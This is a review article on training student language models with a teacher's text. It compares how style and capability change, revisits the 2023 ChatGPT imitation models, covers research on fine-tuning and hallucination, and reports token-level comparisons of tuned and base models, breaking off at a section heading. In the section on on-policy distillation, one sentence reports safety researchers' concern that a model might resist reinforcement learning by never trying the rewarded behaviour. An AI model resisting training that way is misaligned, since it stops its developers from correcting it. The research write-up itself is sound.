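# Fine-tuning language models on a teacher's outputs: what changes in style and what changes in capability

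## How a model is trained on a teacher's text, and how style is told apart from capability

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model computes the probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Developers often use text written by another model to adjust them. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the text is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student.

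Researchers disagree about what a student model learns from a teacher's text. In many experiments since 2023, the student came to sound like its teacher but gained no ability or even lost some, while in others it became more capable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), collects results of both kinds. In one study, training on just ten examples with corrupted content substantially raised a model's reasoning scores, which suggests that the model had mostly learned a format. Other studies found that training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve at all.

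### From base model to student

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web, one at a time. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and much mathematics, but it only continues text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reprints an early example in which someone asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it replied with another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of such requests exist, but it is useless as an answer.

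The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with suitable answers and continue training the model to predict tokens. Unlike in pretraining, the model learns to predict only the answer's tokens, with the prompt as context. Two further stages often follow. In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin note that these marks may come from people or from another language model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and receives a reward when it gets them right.

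Human writers could supply the answers for SFT, but a strong model produces them faster and in any quantity, including the long reasoning traces (written working before the final answer) that few people would want to write. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of laboratories' technical reports, describes how common this has become. The Chinese company DeepSeek used plain SFT to train compact Qwen and Llama models on traces from its large reasoning model R1. According to Google's report on Gemma 3, much of that model's post-training relied on a large teacher. Plain SFT requires only the teacher's text, so it also works when the teacher's parameters are secret.

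Developers with fuller access to the teacher can use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token. This gives more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning, where the reward is a single number for a whole attempt. Qwen3's developers reported that it took roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Safety researchers have another reason to train a model on a teacher's text. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a set of experiments from 2026, started from the worry that a model might resist reinforcement learning by never trying the behaviour that the reward is meant to strengthen. Text from another model would supply examples of that behaviour.

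### The loss, token by token

SFT minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood. Yu and colleagues define it as an average over all the examples in the training set. For a single example it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $T$ is the number of tokens in the target answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before it. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the target token given the prompt and the answer so far. The log of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign ensures that the loss is never negative. The loss is zero only if the student assigns probability 1 to every token the teacher wrote. During training the student always continues from the teacher's tokens, but afterwards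 it has to continue from its own.

If the student gives a target token a probability of 0.9, that token adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss (with natural logarithms). A token given a probability of only 0.01 adds 4.61, about 44 times as much. The difference in training signal is smaller. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, as the probability minus 1. The slope is −0.1 for the likely token and −0.99 for the unlikely one, so the training signal on the unlikely token's own logit is about ten times as strong.

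The formula does not account for how much a token matters. A token to which the student gives probability 0.01 adds 4.61 to the loss, whether it is the "Certainly" at the start of an answer or the step that decides a proof. *PriFT* (2026) makes this equal weighting explicit by multiplying each token's term by a weight, which is 1 for every token in ordinary SFT. With equal weights, a token's contribution depends only on the probability the student gives it, and with an unfamiliar teacher a good part of the loss comes from phrasing.

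Researchers tried many other weights in 2026. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) compares a method that favours tokens to which the student already assigns high probability with one that favours low-probability tokens, and proposes trimming both extremes. All of these methods compute the weight from the student's own predictions, but Yu and colleagues observe that methods relying on probability or loss alone do not reliably distinguish a hard reasoning step from noise.

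### Whose text the student learns from

The effect of training depends heavily on whether the answer to a prompt comes from the student itself, from the student under a different prompt, or from another model. Text the student generates normally consists mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so training on it changes the student little.

A developer can also add an instruction to the prompts, collect a model's answers, and train the same model on them with the instruction removed. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* did this with an instruction telling each model to talk like a pirate. Pirate talk is improbable without that instruction, so the student has something to learn even though it generated the text itself. The students lost little or nothing on the benchmarks except IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about form and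 directly penalises some features of pirate talk. But a prompt can change more than style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a student write solutions to programming problems while it could see a reference answer. The student programmed worse after training on those solutions.

Training answers written by another model are called off-model data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes close to a clean comparison, in which the content stays fixed while the writer changes. The experimenters started with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that were meant to instil a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, in a small student model, Qwen3.5-4B. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite one copy of the answers and the student rewrite another. Training on the student's version preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult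 science questions, but training on GPT-4.1's version instilled the trait more strongly. Using a stronger teacher did not remove the harm to accuracy, so the harm does not come simply from imitating a weak writer.

### Measuring style

In these experiments, style means roughly whatever can change in an answer without changing its substance. Researchers measure it by the length of answers, the use of lists and headings, tone, and the frequency of particular words.

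Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two Tülu 3 models, both built on the same base model, explain what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The model trained with SFT alone writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The model that also went through preference tuning writes a longer answer, with numbered points under bold labels, then bulleted applications and numbered challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar.

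Length and list items are easy to count, and word choice takes slightly more work to measure. Huang and colleagues collected answers to the same 10,000 questions, counted the words in each answer, gave less weight to words common to all answers, and plotted the result. In the plot, answers that the teacher and student had composed jointly were closer to the student's own answers than the teacher's were. Because the questions were identical, subject matter cannot explain the difference, though different ways of solving the problems might explain some of it. Tone is harder to measure and usually needs a human or machine judge.

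### Measuring capability

The simplest measure of capability is accuracy, the share of test questions with checkable answers that the model gets right, usually in one attempt. *AGPO* (2026) points out that such a score mainly reflects the answer the model tends to settle on. This is the model's default behaviour. In the sense that matters for the dispute, capability is what the model can do under the best available prompting or sampling, and elicitation is the work of getting from the default behaviour to that capability.

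A model can score far below its ability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With minimal prompting, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a few lines of text) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of the best programs of this size work by adding a short prompt. Since 545 bytes is too little to teach school mathematics, the model must already have had the ability when its score was low.

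A second measure, pass@k, gives the model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out. Take a model that always solves half of the problems and never the other half. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@64 is 50% as well. Another model solves every problem, but only one time in twenty. Its pass@1 is a miserable 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. Training that turned the second model into the first would look like a triumph to anyone who measured single attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports the whole curve from 1 to 256 attempts, since the two ends can move in opposite directions.

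In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that inserting the observed success rate into the formula gives values that are consistently too low. Its remedy is to sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n without replacement are all wrong.

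*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k as the boundary of what a model can solve by reasoning, but pass@k can overstate or understate that boundary. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing finds the right answer 25% of the time in one attempt and 99% of the time within sixteen, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. Even on open-answer questions, flawed reasoning sometimes produces the right number, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts for that reason. Pass@k can also miss problems a model is able to solve. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a more than 75% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning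 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calls pass@256 an empirical proxy for the boundary, which seems about right.

### Lost, or only unused

A score can fall after fine-tuning because the model has lost the ability, because it still has the ability but no longer uses it by default, or for a reason that has little to do with the ability. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model whose mathematical correctness rose from 40.6% to 65.0% with training while it stopped obeying format constraints. Asked for the remainder of a polynomial division in lowercase only, it found the right remainder but wrote a capital R. A grader that checks the instruction marks this as a failure, which reflects a decline in instruction following rather than in algebra.

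Researchers use recovery tests to find out whether a damaged model has lost an ability or only stopped using it. They try to restore the ability by means too weak to have taught it. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* offers several examples. In one, after training the student on the teacher's text, the experimenters briefly retrained it on answers it had written to everyday chat requests before that training. Such answers contain at most some simple arithmetic, so if accuracy on olympiad problems returns, the student had not lost the skill.

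In another test, they began the answer with a few words from the original student and let the retrained student continue. Because these words might give away part of the solution, they also gave the same openings to Llama models. A Qwen student trained on Llama's text improved much faster than the Llama models did, which suggests that the opening had returned it to its old way of working.

They also compared the student before and after training at up to 64 attempts per problem, to see whether the gap would close. It only narrowed, and that result alone cannot rule out some real loss of ability. Success in a recovery test is good evidence that the ability survived, but failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. The recovery method must also be too weak to teach the ability itself. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems may restore a score on olympiad problems, but it could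 have taught the skill afresh.

### Where the line is in dispute

All of this assumes that one can tell which parts of an answer are style. Huang and colleagues explicitly split the loss into a sum over capability tokens, which bear directly on solving the task (such as code and numbers), and a sum over style tokens, which express tone or link one thought to the next ("wait", "but"). They had the teacher model mark the style passages in 100,000 segments of reasoning from each of the two models, then trained small classifiers on the marks. The division therefore depends on one model's judgments under one prompt. They also cite evidence against it, since "Wait" and "Hmm" may contribute to complex reasoning. A model often checks its last step after writing "wait", so it may check less if it unlearns the word.

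The off-model experiments use a much broader definition of "reasoning style", which includes the phrases a model uses, the order of its steps, how it breaks up a problem and which checks it makes. A change of style in this sense can reduce accuracy, so the claim that training changed "only the style" is much less reassuring.

Lambert has a different objection to using "style" dismissively. Since about 2023, critics have called tuning "style transfer", meaning that it changes tone, lists, hedging and length without adding capability. Lambert replies that style is closely tied to the information itself, and that people value it for good reason. This is a persuasive argument for the value of a well-organised answer, but it does not establish whether a model with a new style can solve anything it could not solve before.

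Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined precisely enough for the two camps to be arguing about the same thing. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a chosen score on a task. A short program means that the model already held most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so experiments yield only upper bounds. They also don't set a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to pick one.

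## The 2023 copies of ChatGPT: well rated by readers, no better at the tasks

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a small assistant that cost less than $600 to make and seemed to match OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003. The researchers (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*) had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on this text for three hours. Five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

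The result surprised the researchers, who warned that their evaluation was small. They noticed that Alpaca wrote short answers, as its teacher did, but that it seemed to hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently) more often. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been true since 1974.

Another copy followed later that month. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a team from several universities fine-tuned LLaMA 13B for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. The team had GPT-4 grade each model's answers to 80 questions, with up to ten points per answer. Vicuna scored 638 out of a possible 800 and ChatGPT 693. The team advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a footnote that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage overstates Vicuna's quality because GPT-4 scored poor answers not far below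 good ones. Even untuned LLaMA 13B scored 513 when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna.

Many people in the industry concluded that companies such as OpenAI would soon lose their advantage over freely available models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion by building copies of ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). The first version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, came out in May 2023, two months after Alpaca.

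### Building and grading the copies

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish broad imitation, which means copying everything the teacher does, from targeted imitation, which means copying it on a single task. For broad imitation, they gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers. The prompts were more varied than those in an established instruction dataset of similar size. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording, between a prompt and its closest match in the same dataset was 8% for the new data and 61% for the established one.

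The data for targeted imitation came from ChatGPT, which wrote 6,000 short factual questions with answers and summarized 200,000 passages. The questions were modelled on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions answerable from Wikipedia.

The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Each student was trained with plain supervised fine-tuning, in one pass over between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text.

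About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. For each comparison, three workers saw two unlabelled answers and picked the better one or declared a tie, and the majority decided the result. GPT-4 served as a second judge. The researchers also ran four benchmarks with checkable answers: Natural Questions, GSM8K (school word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects).

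The workers judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it does not mean that they usually preferred the copy. GPT-4's ratings were similar but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. But broad imitation did not raise untuned LLaMA's score on any of the four benchmarks, and it lowered some. As the researchers added more data, the ratings soon levelled off and the benchmark scores stayed flat or declined.

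Unlike the benchmarks, the human evaluation did not cover programming. The researchers had removed those prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. The copies also deserved part of their good ratings, since they stayed on task while untuned LLaMA often failed to follow an instruction at all. The readers went wrong in comparing the copies with ChatGPT, which also follows instructions and gets far more of the facts right.

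### How the copies came to sound like ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the mismatch between ratings and task performance to style. They compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts, then compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set it gave to those prompts. The second comparison gives a rough ceiling on similarity, since ChatGPT's formatting can vary between answers to the same prompt.

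| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | Copy, 20M tokens | Copy, 80M tokens | Copy, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
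| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change in style came early in training. After 20 million tokens, the copy already sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, and only its use of lists was still far from ChatGPT's.

One of their examples shows how this could mislead a reader. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a model's behaviour according to the rewards it happens to collect, which makes the adjustments noisy. An actor-critic method adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and comparing the rewards against that estimate reduces the noise. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and included this point. The copy's answer had the same structure, with an opening overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing paragraph that began with "Overall".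 But it claimed that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judge the whole answer to be completely inaccurate, though only a reader who already knew the subject would notice the errors.

The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not give readers the same content in different styles, which they would have needed to do to show that style caused the high ratings. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did reproduce the mismatch on Alpaca's own data in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples. A judge model preferred the student's answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training, while the student's accuracy on a set of factual questions kept out of the training data fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

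The loss in accuracy was small and avoidable. When the same researchers updated only the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, factual accuracy rose to 86.0% and the judge still preferred the student 47.2% of the time. Most of the gain in ratings therefore did not depend on whatever had lowered accuracy.

### Whether later rankings corrected the bias

Gudibande and colleagues recommended using expert raters and harder prompts. They thought GPT-4 might be a cheap substitute for human raters on some tasks, but they also took its agreement with the crowd workers as a sign that language models may share some human biases.

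Two widely used rankings introduced statistical corrections for style in 2024. AlpacaEval, in which a model judges pairs of answers, began to estimate how the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. Chatbot Arena, which the group behind Vicuna had built on the votes of ordinary users, added a ranking with style control, which estimates how much length, headings, lists and bold type sway the votes and subtracts that effect from each model's score.

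These corrections make it harder for a model to climb a ranking with longer or more heavily formatted answers, but they would have done little to prevent the mistake of 2023. Style control removes the advantage an answer gains from its formatting, and the copies of ChatGPT had almost no such advantage to remove because they formatted their answers almost exactly as ChatGPT did. The comparison would still have depended on whether readers noticed false claims. Neither correction measures a confident tone. Checking each claim in an answer against outside sources addresses the problem more directly, and some researchers now do this automatically.

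### Targeted data and better base models

Broad imitation lowered the 13B model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 15. Training on the 6,000 targeted questions raised it to 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31. The 7B model's score followed the same pattern, falling from 17 to 10 with broad data and rising to 22 with targeted data.

The 13B student probably did not gain those seven points by learning new facts, because six thousand questions cannot cover many of the facts that the benchmark tests. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and the answers in the targeted examples were only a few words long. These examples may mostly have taught the student to give facts it already knew in the form that the benchmark requires. Format could also explain why broad data lowered the score. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a conflict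 between conversational training data and the format of the benchmarks. If that is right, the student forgot less and learned less than the fall from 20 to 15 and the rise to 27 suggest.

Summarisation fits the contrast less well. On news articles, targeted data raised the 7B model's score (a measure of word overlap with a reference summary) from 22.1 to 29.2, but broad data raised it almost as far, to 28.7. The 13B model scored 27.3 untuned, 30.7 with broad data and 33.6 with targeted data, while ChatGPT scored 39.9. Summarising needs little knowledge beyond the article, so learning to follow instructions already makes a model much better at it.

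Using a larger base model improved benchmark scores and ratings far more reliably than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that open developers should focus on improving base models. The students differed in more than size, however, because the smallest, GPT-2, was also older and had different pretraining data. The researchers acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for quality.

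The researchers also found that the copies produced less toxic text as training went on, because the copies picked up ChatGPT's way of declining certain requests. They consider imitation a cheap substitute for hand-written training answers if a developer already has a strong base model.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" lists several reasons why its conclusions might not hold. ChatGPT's pretraining data is secret and may have included the benchmark questions, which would make the gap between it and the copies look larger than it was. The copies were trained only by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's text, although a teacher can also supply the feedback for reinforcement learning. The data collection was simple, and better-chosen prompts might have taught the copies more with the same number of tokens. There was also only about a thousandth as much imitation data as pretraining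 data, and the paper leaves open whether a vastly larger collection would close the gap. Later students did gain ability from a different kind of text, teachers' long worked solutions, which this experiment did not test.

### The argument that unknown facts teach a model to guess

Gudibande and colleagues suggest that imitating a better model may do harm. They argue that when a student learns to give answers it doesn't have the knowledge to support, it is learning to guess. They credit the idea to Leo Gao, Yoav Goldberg and John Schulman.

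The earliest version is by Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did, as SFT does. Suppose the demonstrator knows something that the model does not. The demonstrator has no need to ask about it, so the model learns not to ask either, and has to fill the gap by itself. The probability of a text $x$ can be written as

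$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ stands for the information that the model lacks. Sampling from $P(x)$ amounts to drawing some $h$ at random, according to how plausible the model finds it, and then writing as if $h$ were an observed fact. The result is a guess in the demonstrator's confident voice. Gao's main worry is that nothing in the output reveals that this has happened.

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder that training a language model on correct answers can teach it to make things up. If the training data includes the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo", but the model has no information about the film, it learns to answer without the relevant knowledge. Schulman predicted that this would make models trained by Alpaca's method hallucinate more, because a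 small student model has less knowledge than its teacher.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argues that memorising the answer "Solo" does a student no harm unless it generalises and learns to answer any question of this form with a plausible name, whether or not it has the right one. A student may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because its teacher could not. Goldberg concludes that such students need reinforcement learning, which penalises wrong guesses. One reader objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT experiments, models trained with SFT hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained further with reinforcement learning. Only an experiment could settle whether students generalise in the harmful way.

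### Experiments with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out what the model knew, they asked each factual question using ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other questions.

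The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy was at its best, it had picked up few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. The damage came with longer training. Across all the runs, a linear formula predicted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

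Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. In the worst case, a model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts alone correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions about the facts it had originally known best, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point.

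The damage also spread to unrelated questions. For instance, learning unknown answers about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. They also found that training on facts the model only sometimes got right worked better than training on facts it always got right. This counts against the strong form of the view, associated with the 2023 model LIMA, that tuning teaches only a format.

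The copies of ChatGPT went through their data once, so by this account they should have learned few unknown facts. That makes guessing a doubtful explanation for their falling scores, although training settings differ too much between the two studies for a firm comparison. However, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that factual accuracy can fall even within a single pass. Across five LLaMA models, accuracy peaked at 240 examples. When LLaMA-3-8B was trained on facts it had never completed correctly, increasing the number of examples from 240 to 1,920 lowered its accuracy by 8.9 points, to 45.5. After training on 1,920 examples of facts it half knew, it scored 57.5.

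Ye and colleagues then took the parameters that had changed most and reset them to their values before fine-tuning. They could undo up to 90% of the total change without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than ten points. So at least some of the missing knowledge was still in the model.

These results don't establish that a habit of guessing causes the errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs (2025)* cites work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which would produce errors without that habit. Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, tested the rival explanations. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If a habit of guessing were the cause, both kinds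 should do equal damage, since both were new to the model.

After training on a million invented facts about places with name-like names, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points, compared with at most four when random codes replaced the names. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues gradually made the names less name-like, and the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones that the network represents in a similar way, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, pushes the model toward placing Milan there too.

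This undermines the guessing argument as an explanation of why models forget what they knew. But Gao, Goldberg and Schulman were mainly concerned with questions whose answers the model had never known, while Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions it used to get right. An experiment in which the model can decline to answer comes closer to testing the original claim.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran an experiment with Qwen3-4B. They split human-written answers into individual claims and questioned the base model repeatedly to find which claims it could recall. They then trained three students on versions of the answers in which the base model knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Every version included the same 302 examples of declining to answer. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the student trained only on known claims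 declined 214 times, the one trained on the half-known version declined 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims declined 4 times.

The guessing argument predicts this result. The student trained on known material also made more reliable claims, with outside evidence supporting 51.8% of them, against about 39% for each of the others. But it was more cautious and made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 against the half-and-half student's 4,268. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and the training answers differed somewhat in how many claims they contained.

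Becker and colleagues also trained the student on answers written by its own base model, but this did not reduce false claims compared with ordinary SFT. A base model fabricates too, and a student trained on its text learns to repeat the fabrications.

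## Comparing tuned and untuned models word by word: openers, hedges and disclaimers

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time to find out which words tuning changes. Ratings and benchmark scores can't show this because they describe whole answers. The tuned and base models agreed on most tokens and differed mainly on greetings, transitions and disclaimers. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering.

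### Ranking the tokens of an answer

The tuned model first answers a question, choosing its most probable token at each step. For each position in the answer, the experimenters give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, then rank all possible next tokens by the probability the base model gives them. If the tuned model's token ranks first, the position is unshifted. If it ranks second or third, the position is marginal, since the base model might well have produced the same token when sampling. If it ranks lower, the position is shifted.

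One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model's answer when asked who created Superman. It opens with "Thank you for asking!", names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and describes them as "two American comic book artists and writers". After the words "comic book", the two models gave the following probabilities for the next token ("cre" is probably the start of "creators").

| Rank | Base model | Tuned model |
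|---|---|---|
| 1 | writers (58.2%) | artists (48.4%) |
| 2 | cre (16.4%) | writers (45.4%) |
| 3 | artists (13.2%) | cre (3.3%) |
| 4 | authors (6.0%) | authors (2.8%) |
| 5 | fans (4.6%) | writ (0.1%) |

The tuned model wrote "artists", which the base model ranked third, so the position counts as marginal. If it had written "authors", the position would count as shifted. The base model's first choice, "writers", is just as true, and the tuned model was nearly undecided between "writers" and "artists", so a change in rank is not always a change in substance. Ranks also don't show every change in confidence, because a token whose probability rises from 40% to 99% still counts as unshifted if it was ranked first both times.

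### Which tokens changed

Lin and colleagues compared the models on 1,000 instructions. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, so 92.2% were among the base model's top three and 7.8% were shifted. They also compared Llama-2-7B with a later version of Vicuna, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They give the shifted share across the three pairs as 5% to 7% in one place and 5% to 8% in another; the wider range fits the Llama figures better. Vicuna is the most relevant case here because it was fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, and it showed a pattern similar to the others.

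Many of the shifted words open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great question") or begin a list ("Here are some"). Others introduce a caveat or a refusal, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". "Remember" typically begins a closing reminder. The facts mostly came at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and details of the animal's weight and length.

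The models also differed most near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues measured this partly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $y$. The divergence fell as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token was on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of long answers the base model often gave that token a probability close to 1.

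Tuning does not account for all of the measured difference, because the two models were given different prompts. The tuned model's prompt used its official template, which for Llama 2 included a long instruction to be safe, respectful and honest. The base model's prompt contained only the question and a marker for the answer. Some of the disclaimers may therefore come from that instruction rather than from training.

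### Getting the style from a prompt

If tuning changes only a few words of style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), which places a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question and leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. The text consists of a system prompt that describes a helpful, honest and safe assistant in general terms, followed by three example questions with answers. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a polite refusal that suggests something better. The other two are about police interrogation and renewable energy, and their answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list, and end with a summary and an offer of more help.

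GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored safety on another 200 instructions designed to provoke harmful answers. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
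| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt scored higher than tuning. Human annotators who compared 100 pairs of answers mostly saw no difference. For Mistral-7B, they declared a tie 71.1% of the time, preferred URIAL 20.0% of the time and preferred the tuned model 8.9% of the time. In one case, tuning seems to have introduced a factual error. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it was now Meta, while the tuned version said the name had not changed.

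These are again ratings of chat answers, which overstated how good the 2023 copies of ChatGPT were. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B examples with plain answers and no system prompt, GPT-4 scored its factuality at 3.56. With URIAL the score was 4.16, although the model had the same parameters and so the same knowledge. The new prompt may have led the model to make more accurate statements, or GPT-4 may have scored the answers higher because they were more polished. We can't tell which from the scores. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models were weak at mathematics and programming, whether with URIAL or with tuning, and they accept that such tasks may still need tuning.

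### Low-rank and full tuning

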